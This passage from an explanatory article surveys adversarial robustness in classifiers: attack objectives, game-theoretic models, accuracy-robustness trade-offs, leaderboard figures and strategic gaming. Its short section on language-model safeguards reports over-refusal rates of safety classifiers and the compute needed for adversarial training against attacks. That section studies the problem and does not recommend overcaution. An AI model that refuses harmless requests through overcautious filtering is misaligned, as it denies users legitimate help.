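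Robey and colleagues' remedy is to give the attacker and the defender different objectives. For each wrong class j, the attacker searches for the allowed change δ that maximises the margin f_j(x+δ) − f_y(x+δ), where y is the true class. The largest margin over all wrong classes is positive if some allowed change causes an error and negative if none does. Apart from exact ties, maximising the margin is therefore equivalent to maximising the 0-1 loss, but the margin has a gradient that the attacker can follow and the 0-1 loss does not. The defender then adjusts the network to lower cross-entropy on the perturbed input. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker does not maximise the quantity that the defender minimises.

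Robey and colleagues call this attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks available, accuracy under BETA was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and BETA ran about five times faster.

Training with BETA prevented a known kind of decline in accuracy during training. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under a ten-step attack peaked at 46.7 per cent and fell to 39.9 per cent by the end. With BETA, it fell only from 45.7 to 45.4 per cent. At their peaks, however, the two networks were practically equal under a stronger attack, at 44.4 and 44.3 per cent. Using the wrong objective for the attacker therefore apparently did little harm if training stopped in time. It is more dangerous in testing, where a weak attack makes any network look more robust than it is.

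This appears to have happened in results from Ehrenberg and colleagues, who attacked an undefended VGG network trained on German road signs. Its accuracy was 15.4 per cent under the "adversarial" attack, but only 5.8 per cent under an attack that sought errors only within the same category of sign. Exact attacks could not produce these numbers, because an exact adversarial attack would succeed on every image where the selective one did. The network therefore classified at least 9.6 per cent of the 12,630 test images, or about 1,200, correctly under the supposedly stronger attack and wrongly under the weaker one.

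Both attacks had the same budget and number of steps but different objectives. The adversarial attack lowered the probability of the true class, while the selective one raised the probability of a chosen wrong class. With 43 classes, the lost probability can spread across many wrong classes without any one of them overtaking the true class, so the failure described by Robey and colleagues is the likely cause. The failure also appeared, to a smaller degree, in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 to resist errors between categories. The network kept 25 per cent accuracy under the adversarial attack and 23.8 per cent under an attack aimed only at errors within a category. Adversarial accuracies in such comparisons are therefore best read as upper estimates.

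The margin must be stricter for selective opponents. If an opponent wants only "yield", it is not enough for "yield" to beat "stop", because "speed limit" might beat both. For opponents with ranked preferences, Ehrenberg and colleagues found it helpful to subtract the largest probability of any label the opponent did not want.

### Does it matter who moves first?

Adversarial training assumes that the opponent sees the finished classifier. An opponent who has to commit to a plan of attack first is weaker. Writing L(f, a) for the loss of classifier f under attack plan a, we have

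$$\max_a\min_f L(f,a)\;\le\;\min_f\max_a L(f,a).$$

On the left, the designer knows the plan and trains against it. The worst-case loss on the right is an upper bound, as before. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) states that, for zero-sum games in general, following is never worse than leading, and the two are equally good only if there is an equilibrium.

Such an equilibrium is a saddle point, meaning that the classifier and the plan of attack are each the best response to the other. The worst-case design is then also the best design against a weaker opponent committed to that plan. In the footbridge example, the heavy bridge and the flood form a saddle point.

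If a classifier must always give the same answer to the same input, the game between it and the attacker may have no saddle point. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, examined two classes whose inputs form overlapping bell curves on a line. If perturbations carry no penalty, the attacker can push every point towards the boundary, and the best boundary stays where it was. This is an equilibrium, but it depends on the attacker being willing to move points even where that achieves nothing.

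If each change carries even a small penalty, the attacker moves only the points that it can get across the boundary. Positive examples near the boundary then cross to the negative side, and the few examples left in the strip they came from are negative. The designer's best reply is to relabel that strip as negative, which gives the attacker a new boundary to exploit. Pinot and colleagues prove that, for any pair of fixed choices, either the attacker or the designer can do better by changing.

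Randomising can end it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with three points on a line. Half of all examples are negative and lie at 0. The rest are positive, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each example by up to 1. One classifier labels only points below −½ as positive, and the other only points above ½. Each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered examples and all of the attacked ones.

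The designer can do better by tossing a coin to choose between the two classifiers for each decision. The attacker can still move the positive examples to 0, where both classifiers reject them. But a negative example can fool only one of the classifiers, whichever way it moves, so that attack works half the time. The expected loss falls from 1 to ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. If the attacker always moved negative examples to the right, the designer could switch to the classifier that accepts only the left and reduce the loss to ½. An attacker who commits first should therefore toss a coin as well, and then neither side can improve.

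The designer in this example can use only these two classifiers or a mixture of them. Always answering "negative" would give a loss of ½, a lower loss than either classifier or their mixture.

Meunier and colleagues also prove that, in general, if the designer may choose any probability distribution over a class of classifiers, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the order of moves does not matter. The loss must be bounded and satisfy a mild continuity condition, which the 0-1 loss meets for two-class neural networks with continuous activation functions. The attacker always has an optimal plan. The designer may not have one, but it can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. The attacker may know the distribution but must not know which classifier the designer has drawn, or it would again face a fixed classifier.

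In tests on CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues' mixture of networks was 55 per cent accurate under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42 per cent for adversarial training. A stronger attack might lower the mixture's figure. A designer may also be able to keep most of the benefit with a deterministic classifier. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes drawing the random numbers for many copies of a randomised classifier in advance, fixing them, and letting the copies vote. With enough copies, the loss of the resulting deterministic classifier is closely related to that of the randomised one. The new classifier may fall outside the class that the designer started from, so this does not contradict the examples without a saddle point.

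When opponents have their own goals, the game is usually not zero-sum, and the order of moves has different effects than in a zero-sum game. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* gives examples in which both sides prefer the agents to move first, which is impossible when one side's gain is the other's loss.

Randomising can still help there. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, point out that the best mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, because a single classifier is a mixture with all its weight on one classifier. In one of their simulations, positive examples form a disc and an equal number of negative ones surround it. The best single classifier of the kind they allowed misclassified about 43 per cent of examples after gaming, and an even mixture of two misclassified about 34 per cent. Many negative applicants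 could manage the effort of satisfying one classifier but not both, and a half chance of acceptance was not worth that effort. Their other illustration, in which the error falls from 61 to 50 per cent, is less convincing, since rejecting everyone would also give 50 per cent.

### Other attack sizes and types

A larger attack budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value therefore also withstands every change of up to 4/255. Accuracy under the worst attack cannot rise as the budget grows.

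Some networks seem to break this rule. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the form of adversarial training that needs the least computation, alters each training input by one full-size step. One network trained this way in Robey and colleagues' experiments ended with 94.2 per cent accuracy under the same attack, but 75.4 per cent on unaltered images and 1.5 per cent under a ten-step attack with the same budget. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared perturbations of 20, 60 and 100 per cent of the full length before and after this kind of collapse. Larger perturbations did more damage before the collapse, but smaller ones did more afterwards.

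Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute the collapse to training only on perturbations of the maximum size, which distorts the boundary between classes. The network learns to classify the one altered version of each image it is trained on, but not versions with smaller changes in the same direction. This does not contradict the rule about nested budgets, because the network's effective uncertainty set contained only one change for each input, so it never had a defence against the whole budget.

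Even when training succeeds, a defence against large attacks can be a poor defence against small ones. *SORA* (2026) tests several fast training methods on CIFAR-10. With N-FGSM, a network trained for changes of 4/255 was 66.4 per cent accurate under a ten-step attack, while one trained for 16/255 was only 61.2 per cent accurate on unaltered images. An attack cannot raise that figure, so the second network must do worse than the first at 4/255. Training for a larger attack can also fail completely. With another method, MultiGrad, accuracy under attack was 36.7 per cent when the network was trained for 12/255 and zero when it was trained for 16/255.

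The best defence against attacks of one size may therefore not be the best against attacks of another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured how the accuracy of 30 defended networks falls as the attack grows, and the curves for some pairs of networks cross. The networks' ranks changed when the attack size moved away from the one used in the standard public ranking. When size meant the straight-line distance between images, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by at least five places. When it meant the largest change to any single value, all ten networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, shifted by at least two.

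If two budgets measure the size of a change differently, neither need contain the other. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A budget that lets each number change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, includes every change with a straight-line length of up to 0.031, but not every longer one. The usual test for attacks limited by straight-line length allows 0.5, which is 16 times as far. Protection against the first budget therefore guarantees very little protection against the second, although a network may happen to have some.

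The difference is greatest for sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by a lot. Scionis and colleagues warn that a network can resist small changes spread over the whole image but be substantially weaker against sparse attacks, which existing benchmarks do not test. Enlarging the usual budget, which limits how much each pixel can change, would not solve this. A budget large enough to let one pixel change from black to white would let every pixel change by the full range, so it would include every possible image.

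## How much accuracy does adversarial training cost?

The adversarially trained network that Ehrenberg and colleagues tested was about 13 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary one. Such a loss can have several causes. The data may make it impossible to maximise both accuracy and robustness, in which case no training method can avoid the loss. The network may be too small or trained on too few examples, in which case a larger network and more examples should reduce the loss. Or the uncertainty set may include changes that no real opponent would make, so that training reduces accuracy to protect against them.

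### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task in which robustness provably conflicts with accuracy. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the d weak features equals ηy plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

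With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2 per cent of the time, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The expected value of the average is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a classifier that ignores the reliable feature and uses only the sign of this average is correct 99.87 per cent of the time.

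An opponent who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average is then correct only 0.13 per cent of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack.

Combining the features in some cleverer way does not help much. If the reliable feature is correct with probability p, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

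$$\text{clean accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{adversarial accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95, the limit on adversarial accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19 per cent adversarial accuracy, and one with 96 per cent clean accuracy can have at most 76 per cent.

The reliable feature is correct in 95 per cent of positive examples. After the attack, these examples look exactly like the 5 per cent of unaltered negatives whose reliable feature is wrong. A classifier that errs on only 1 per cent of unaltered negatives can label at most a fifth of that 5 per cent as positive. It therefore correctly labels at most a fifth of the matching attacked positives, or 19 per cent of all positives. It could instead label some of the other 5 per cent of attacked positives correctly, but these look like typical negatives,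 so it would get far fewer positives right for each error.

The argument is about the distribution itself, so unlimited data would not help. The argument also depends on the size of the attack, which here is just large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. The robust classifier is 4.87 percentage points less accurate on unaltered inputs, but it makes fewer errors overall once about 5 per cent of inputs are attacked.

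On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depended on the amount of training data. With few examples, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the altered images acted as extra training data. The benefit shrank with more examples, and on the full datasets the adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

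### Why robustness needs more data

Even where a classifier could be both accurate and robust, learning it may take many more examples than learning one that is only accurate. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose inputs form round clouds in d dimensions, centred on opposite points θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is proportional to d^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an error of at most 1 per cent on unaltered inputs. But if an opponent can change every coordinate by up to ε, the learner needs about ε²√d examples to make the adversarial error equally small, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With substantially fewer, any learning algorithm has an expected adversarial error of about one half, which is no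 better than always giving the same answer.

A rough calculation shows where √d comes from. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the learner uses its one example as the weights, with the signs reversed if the example's label is negative. Each weight is then a true value of about 1 plus noise of about d^(1/4). On a new input, the true values contribute about d to the score, while the noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel out. An opponent can choose the direction of each change to match the weight, so that the effects of the noise add up instead. This lowers the score by about ε × d × d^(1/4), which exceeds d when d is large. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the reduction falls below d once n exceeds roughly ε²√d.

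The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of classifier. In a second model, every input coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding undoes small changes. Most pixels in MNIST images are close to black or white, and adding a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples that Schmidt and colleagues' networks needed to be robust on MNIST.

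Their CIFAR-10 network showed how large the shortage might be. It was about 87 per cent accurate on unaltered test images and 47 per cent under attack, the best published result at the time. Its accuracy under attack was about 50 points higher on training images than on test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training set, so its main problem was that this robustness did not carry over to new images.

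*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) studies predicting a number from inputs that an opponent can alter. It shows that the best achievable worst-case error scales like the sum of the ordinary estimation error and a term that depends on the size of the attack. Below a critical attack size, the first term dominates and robustness hardly changes how fast the error falls as data accumulate. But the critical size shrinks towards zero with more data, so an attack of fixed size eventually accounts for most of the error, and more data cannot remove that part.

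### Do real images contain the conflict?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on standard image datasets. They measured how far each training image is from the nearest image of another class, taking distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. Attacks of the usual size, 0.031, can turn two images into the same image only if the two are at most 0.062 apart. The smallest distance they found in CIFAR-10 was 0.212. The other three datasets they tested were also well separated, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

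They then prove that a classifier can be perfectly robust when the classes are separated. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an opponent moves an input by less than r, the input stays less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class. The classifier therefore labels every input correctly, whether or not the opponent has moved it.

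This proof is correct, but it assumes that the designer knows every possible member of each class. It also requires the classes to be separated across the whole distribution, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the second point but reply that pairs of similar images from different classes must be very rare if none turn up in the test sets.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task would pass the same test. Suppose we draw 60,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each. The distance between two examples is at least the largest of their 10,000 differences in the weak features, so even the closest pair from opposite classes would typically be more than 4 apart. That is about 70 times the attack size of 0.06, a much wider separation than in CIFAR-10, yet accuracy and robustness provably conflict in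 this task. An attack only has to make an example look typical of the other class, not turn it into a copy of another example.

Yang and colleagues have better evidence from training itself. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 99.8 per cent accurate on unaltered training images but 83.5 per cent accurate on test images, compared with 93.8 per cent for an ordinary network. They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on peculiarities of the training set. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one robust network's clean accuracy rose from 91.8 to 93.5 per cent and its adversarial accuracy from 58.1 to 63.2 per cent. Since both measures could improve at once, the network had not reached the limit set by the data, and at least part of its loss came from the training method.

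Such gains can't show where the limit lies, though. To decide between the two views, we would have to hold the attack size fixed and keep adding data and capacity. The data would contain a conflict between accuracy and robustness if the best robust network's accuracy on unaltered images levelled off below that of the best ordinary network, and no conflict if the two eventually matched.

Experiments with generated images come closest to this test. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of images from a generative model. With only the original images, it reached 77.2 per cent clean accuracy and 56.9 per cent adversarial accuracy. With 90 per cent generated images, it reached 94.4 and 73.8 per cent. Both rose by about 17 points with no change in the attack. Extra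 images would also have helped an ordinary network, but much less, since the best ordinary networks are already above 99 per cent. Most of the clean accuracy lost when training on only the original images was therefore probably due to a shortage of data.

Two papers from 2026 report similar results. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* reports that clean and adversarial errors both fell as the training set grew, on three image datasets. *Robust Alignment* reports that a new training method improved both clean and adversarial accuracy, although in one comparison clean accuracy fell by 1.4 per cent while accuracy under the strongest attack rose by 5.1 per cent. None of these experiments shows the remaining loss of accuracy falling to zero.

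### The leaderboard since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It does not show what comparable undefended networks achieve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds those figures for all 186 adversarially trained networks on the list. The table gives the most robust network in each category and the best undefended network trained on any data. All figures are percentages.

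| Images and attack size | Adversarial accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line length 0.5 | 87.3 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and the loss is much greater there.

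All four leaders use the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which suppresses small variations in the internal features of a network that has already had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 this raised adversarial accuracy from 73.7 to 75.3 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

An ordinary network can have an adversarial accuracy close to zero. If it does, the figures in the first row mean that the robust CIFAR-10 network makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one once about 7 per cent of images are attacked. For ImageNet the figure is about 16 per cent. These are high rates for many uses. Yang and colleagues point out, for example, that a self-driving car will rarely encounter altered street signs.

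The best ordinary networks often have better designs or more training data, so the table overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For identical designs, the gaps were 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points. These gaps may understate the loss from adversarial training, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks had extra training data and the ordinary ImageNet networks used an older training recipe.

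Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47 to 75 per cent since 2018, but the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has changed less steadily. Bunzel gives the average clean accuracy of the robust networks published each year and the best ordinary accuracy up to that year. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 6.4 points in 2018, 14.9 in 2020 and 8.1 in 2024. The 2018 difference is misleadingly small because it uses a best ordinary accuracy of 93.6 per cent, while Bunzel's list of designs includes one from 2016 that reached 96 per cent. On ImageNet the difference fell from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024.

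When Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026, the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Bunzel does not appear to have counted a larger network that Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, since its clean accuracy of 95.8 per cent is higher than that of any CIFAR-10 network listed for attacks of 8/255. Its adversarial accuracy is 75.0 per cent, which would rank it just behind the leader on that measure alone. But the leader would make fewer errors than this network only if more than 87 per cent of images were attacked. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues' network has an adversarial accuracy 0.7 points lower than the leader's and a clean accuracy 7.3 points higher.

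### Compute, and attacks that change the picture

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing time. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Their best network, which Amini and colleagues later improved, classifies tiny images into ten classes. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues used a large cluster of Google's AI chips. At the speed they report, their best network would have taken about 43 hours to train, assuming each pass covers 50,000 images.

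Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images each and fitted formulas that predict the loss from the number of parameters and the number and quality of the images. According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute but on more images, reached 71.6 per cent adversarial accuracy, compared with 70.7 per cent for the earlier network, which had 267 million parameters.

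The same formulas predict that adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent, however much compute designers use. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips available in 2024. A forecast over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but it suggests that scaling alone would take far too much compute to be a practical solution.

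To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. By the paper's criteria, 727 of these no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. Some had become ambiguous, while others clearly showed something else, such as a deer where there had been a horse. Without those 727 images, the network's adversarial accuracy would be 79.5 per cent instead of 73.7.

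Three testers from the same team are a small sample, but the finding suggests that the standard attack budget is too large for CIFAR-10, because it allows changes that alter the correct label. A classifier that keeps the old label after such a change counts as robust even though the label is now wrong. In preliminary tests, the attacks used during training also produced images whose correct label had changed. Part of the loss in clean accuracy may therefore come from training networks to ignore differences that people rely on.

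Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less when it defends against smaller attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) applied the same fast training method to the same CIFAR-10 network design at several attack sizes. Clean accuracy was 89.0 per cent at 2/255, 85.7 per cent at 4/255 and 79.8 per cent at 8/255. Ordinary training of that design gives about 96 per cent, so the loss rises from about 7 to 16 points. We can't tell from these figures how much of the increase comes from a conflict in the data and how much from harder training, but in either case a designer who knows that real changes will be small can avoid it by training against small attacks. The uncertainty set may also be too large if it includes opponents with goals that nobody has.

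### Safeguards for language models

Companies that offer language models often add classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers. A classifier that is too cautious also blocks harmless ones, so the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs appears as unnecessary refusals.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes safeguards trained on synthetic examples, which a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. An early version refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of compute to run. The improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic screens all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and uses a more demanding one only for suspicious exchanges. This system refuses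 0.05 per cent of real traffic and uses a fortieth as much compute as a single classifier that examines every exchange in its full context.

These losses are much smaller than those for images, probably in part because the uncertainty set is narrow. The safeguards target only a few kinds of very dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons, rather than every possible error by the model. But small percentages can still mean many refusals when real attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, an extra refusal rate of 0.38 per cent would mean about 38 harmless requests refused for every dangerous one received, and a rate of 0.05 per cent would mean about five.

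Researchers can also limit the loss of accuracy in advance and measure how much compute adversarial training then needs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) did this for text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. It measured the compute needed to bring an attack's success rate down to 10 per cent while keeping accuracy on unaltered text within two points of its starting value. This compute grew in proportion to the model's size raised to the power 0.35 on film reviews and 0.40 on a password-matching task. A model ten times as large therefore needed only about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute for its defence. Its original training took ten times as much, so the defence required less compute relative to that training. The estimates are rough, and training against a weaker, random attack did not reach the target at any size.

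Another option is to use more compute when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that this can improve robustness considerably if training has prepared the model to apply its security rules to unfamiliar inputs. That preparation may involve adversarial training, which can harm performance on ordinary inputs, so the paper recommends it mainly for models used in security applications.

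## What is gained by assuming an opponent with goals of its own?

Spammers want people to read their messages. They gain nothing when a filter blocks legitimate email, but adversarial training assumes an opponent who values that error as much as getting spam through. A designer who knows what spammers want can stop defending against attacks that no spammer would make, and may get a more accurate filter.

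### Games with separate goals

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer have separate utility tables. The spammer gains when spam gets through and loses when the filter catches it. Legitimate messages are worth nothing to the spammer, who cannot alter them. Changing a message also lowers the spammer's utility, since a heavily disguised advertisement sells less.

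Suppose a filter adds up a score for each word and blocks any message above a limit, and one spam message is 3 points over. Adding "meeting" would lower the score by 2 and adding "agenda" would lower it by 1.5, but each addition costs the spammer 1 in lost sales. The spammer needs both words, at a total cost of 2. If delivery is worth 3, the spammer will add them, but if it is worth only 1.5, the spammer will leave the message unchanged and the filter will block it. So a filter can stop a spammer by making evasion cost more than delivery is worth, even if evasion is still possible.

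To calculate the spammer's best disguise and the filter's best reply, Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and utilities. They admit this is unlikely in practice but think each side could make a rough guess.

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) studies a broader class of games in which the two sides' costs are "not necessarily antagonistic". *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) calls the minimax assumption "overly pessimistic" for such games. For example, a fraudster who exploits stolen account details wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam without blocking real mail.

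In their game, both sides choose at the same time, because email providers and credit card companies don't publish full details of their defences. The designer looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own. This takes more knowledge than minimax design, which needs only the attack budget and the designer's own loss. Each side must know the other's loss and act rationally, and there must be exactly one equilibrium. If there are several, each side may prepare for a different one, and the combination can be arbitrarily bad for both. Kanzow found a flaw in the 2009 proof that the equilibrium is unique, and the 2012 paper gives a new set of conditions for uniqueness.

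In *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, the designer, called the "Jury", moves first by publishing a classifier. A "Contestant" who wants the positive label then alters their data at a cost. This model underlies the earlier examples of loan and university applicants. The Jury wants the classifier that performs best after the Contestant has responded. Finding it is NP-hard in general, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

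The problem is much easier if costs are separable, meaning that a move from x to x′ costs c(x′) − c(x) for some function c. Let the positive label be worth 1, and let t be the smallest value of c among all the records that the classifier accepts. An applicant can then reach an accepted record at a cost of at most 1 exactly when c(x) is at least t − 1. However complicated the published classifier is, it ends up accepting everyone above some threshold in c, so the Jury only has to choose that threshold. The drawback is that the Jury can't separate two applicants with the same c, even if only one is qualified. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), Hardt and colleagues showed that nearly optimal classifiers can be computed efficiently for separable costs, and proved impossibility results for general ones.

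These models assume that a change to someone's data never changes their true label. Podimata points out that this assumption is often wrong. A student who switches schools to get a better class rank is gaming the admissions rule, but one who studies more becomes a better candidate, and a university should not try to prevent that.

### What do real attackers want, and how often do they attack?

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) reviewed eight publicised attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They argue that attackers often have an easier way to get what they want. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the written record. Malware authors can buy tools that hide their code from antivirus software. A hat printed with a pattern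 that defeats face recognition also makes its wearer conspicuous.

An attack on Cylance, an antivirus product, is the case that best fits the theory. Outsiders took the product apart and found text that would make it accept malicious files as harmless. Raff and colleagues agree that robust training was one of the few workable defences here. But even this attack aimed at only one kind of error, labelling malware as harmless.

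Eight cases are few, and successful criminals rarely publish their methods, so the review is better evidence about motives than about frequency. Raff and colleagues set their attack rates by judgement. They do give a useful rule for deciding whether a given rate justifies a robust model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that attacks always fool the ordinary model and never fool the robust one, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model then makes fewer errors if

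$$z<pA.$$

If an ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be more than 94.05 per cent accurate to make fewer errors. If an error caused by an attack is ten times as harmful as any other, the robust model can be up to about 8.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one, instead of 0.95. Real robust models also fail under attack, so they need to be more accurate than this on ordinary inputs. Ehrenberg and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was only 45.5 per cent accurate under attack, so it makes fewer errors than their ordinary one only when more than about 23 per cent of images are attacks.

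There is better evidence about people who game a rule for personal benefit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, ran a field experiment in Kenya with an app that recorded how people used their phones. The app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings for being classified a certain way based on their phone use, for example as having a high income. The researchers had first measured how difficult it was to change particular habits by paying randomly chosen participants to change them. People found it easier to change how many texts they sent than how many calls they made, and easier to change outgoing communication than incoming.

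Björkegren and colleagues then trained some decision rules to allow for these changes. When they told participants how the rules worked, predictive performance fell by 17 per cent on average for standard rules, but by only 6 per cent for the adjusted ones. The participants had been offered money to game the rules, so the experiment doesn't measure how common gaming is elsewhere. But the researchers also cite evidence of gaming in New York school exams, hospital report cards and Chinese pollution monitoring, and report that several digital lenders restricted lending after borrowers manipulated their scores.

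### A threshold example

An example in which each input is a single number shows how much the opponent's goal can matter. Half the inputs belong to the negative class and start at 0, and the other half belong to the positive class and start at 1. Each can move by up to 0.75 in either direction. The classifier labels an input positive if it ends at or above a threshold t.

If everyone wants a positive label, negative inputs can reach 0.75 and positive ones can reach 1.75. Any threshold above 0.75 and up to 1.75 therefore classifies everyone correctly. If each input instead moves to cause an error, positive inputs can move down to 0.25. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for several thresholds.

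| Threshold | Nobody moves | Everyone wants a positive label | Every input seeks an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No threshold can beat 50 per cent in the last column, and neither can a more complicated classifier, because both classes can move to 0.5, where any label is wrong for one of them. Under the worst-case objective, a threshold of 0.9 is therefore no better than −1, which accepts everyone, or 2, which rejects everyone. Adversarial training could return any of the three. But if everyone wants a positive label, 0.9 is perfect and the other two are useless.

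The difference comes entirely from the positive inputs. A hostile opponent moves them down towards the negative ones, but qualified applicants who want to be accepted only move up, which helps the classifier separate the two groups.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove a general version of this. The designer can raise any threshold t by the largest distance that people can move, which is 0.75 here. An input at x can reach t + 0.75 exactly when x is at least t, so the new threshold accepts the same people after gaming as the old one did before it. If a threshold of 0.5 is perfect without gaming, then 1.25 is perfect with it. The same argument works with many features if the classifier compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold. If people can move a straight-line distance of up to r and the weight vector β has length ‖β‖, nobody can raise their sum by more than r‖β‖, so the designer raises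 the threshold by that amount. Gaming that the designer fully anticipates therefore doesn't raise the lowest achievable error.

This result holds only if the classifier is linear, everyone wants the positive label, and the designer knows how far each person can raise their total. People must also know the classifier. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies what happens when they don't, and finds that a designer who assumes they do can be misled. In the example, a qualified applicant who believes the threshold is 1.1 when it is 1.25 raises their total only to 1.1, and the classifier rejects them.

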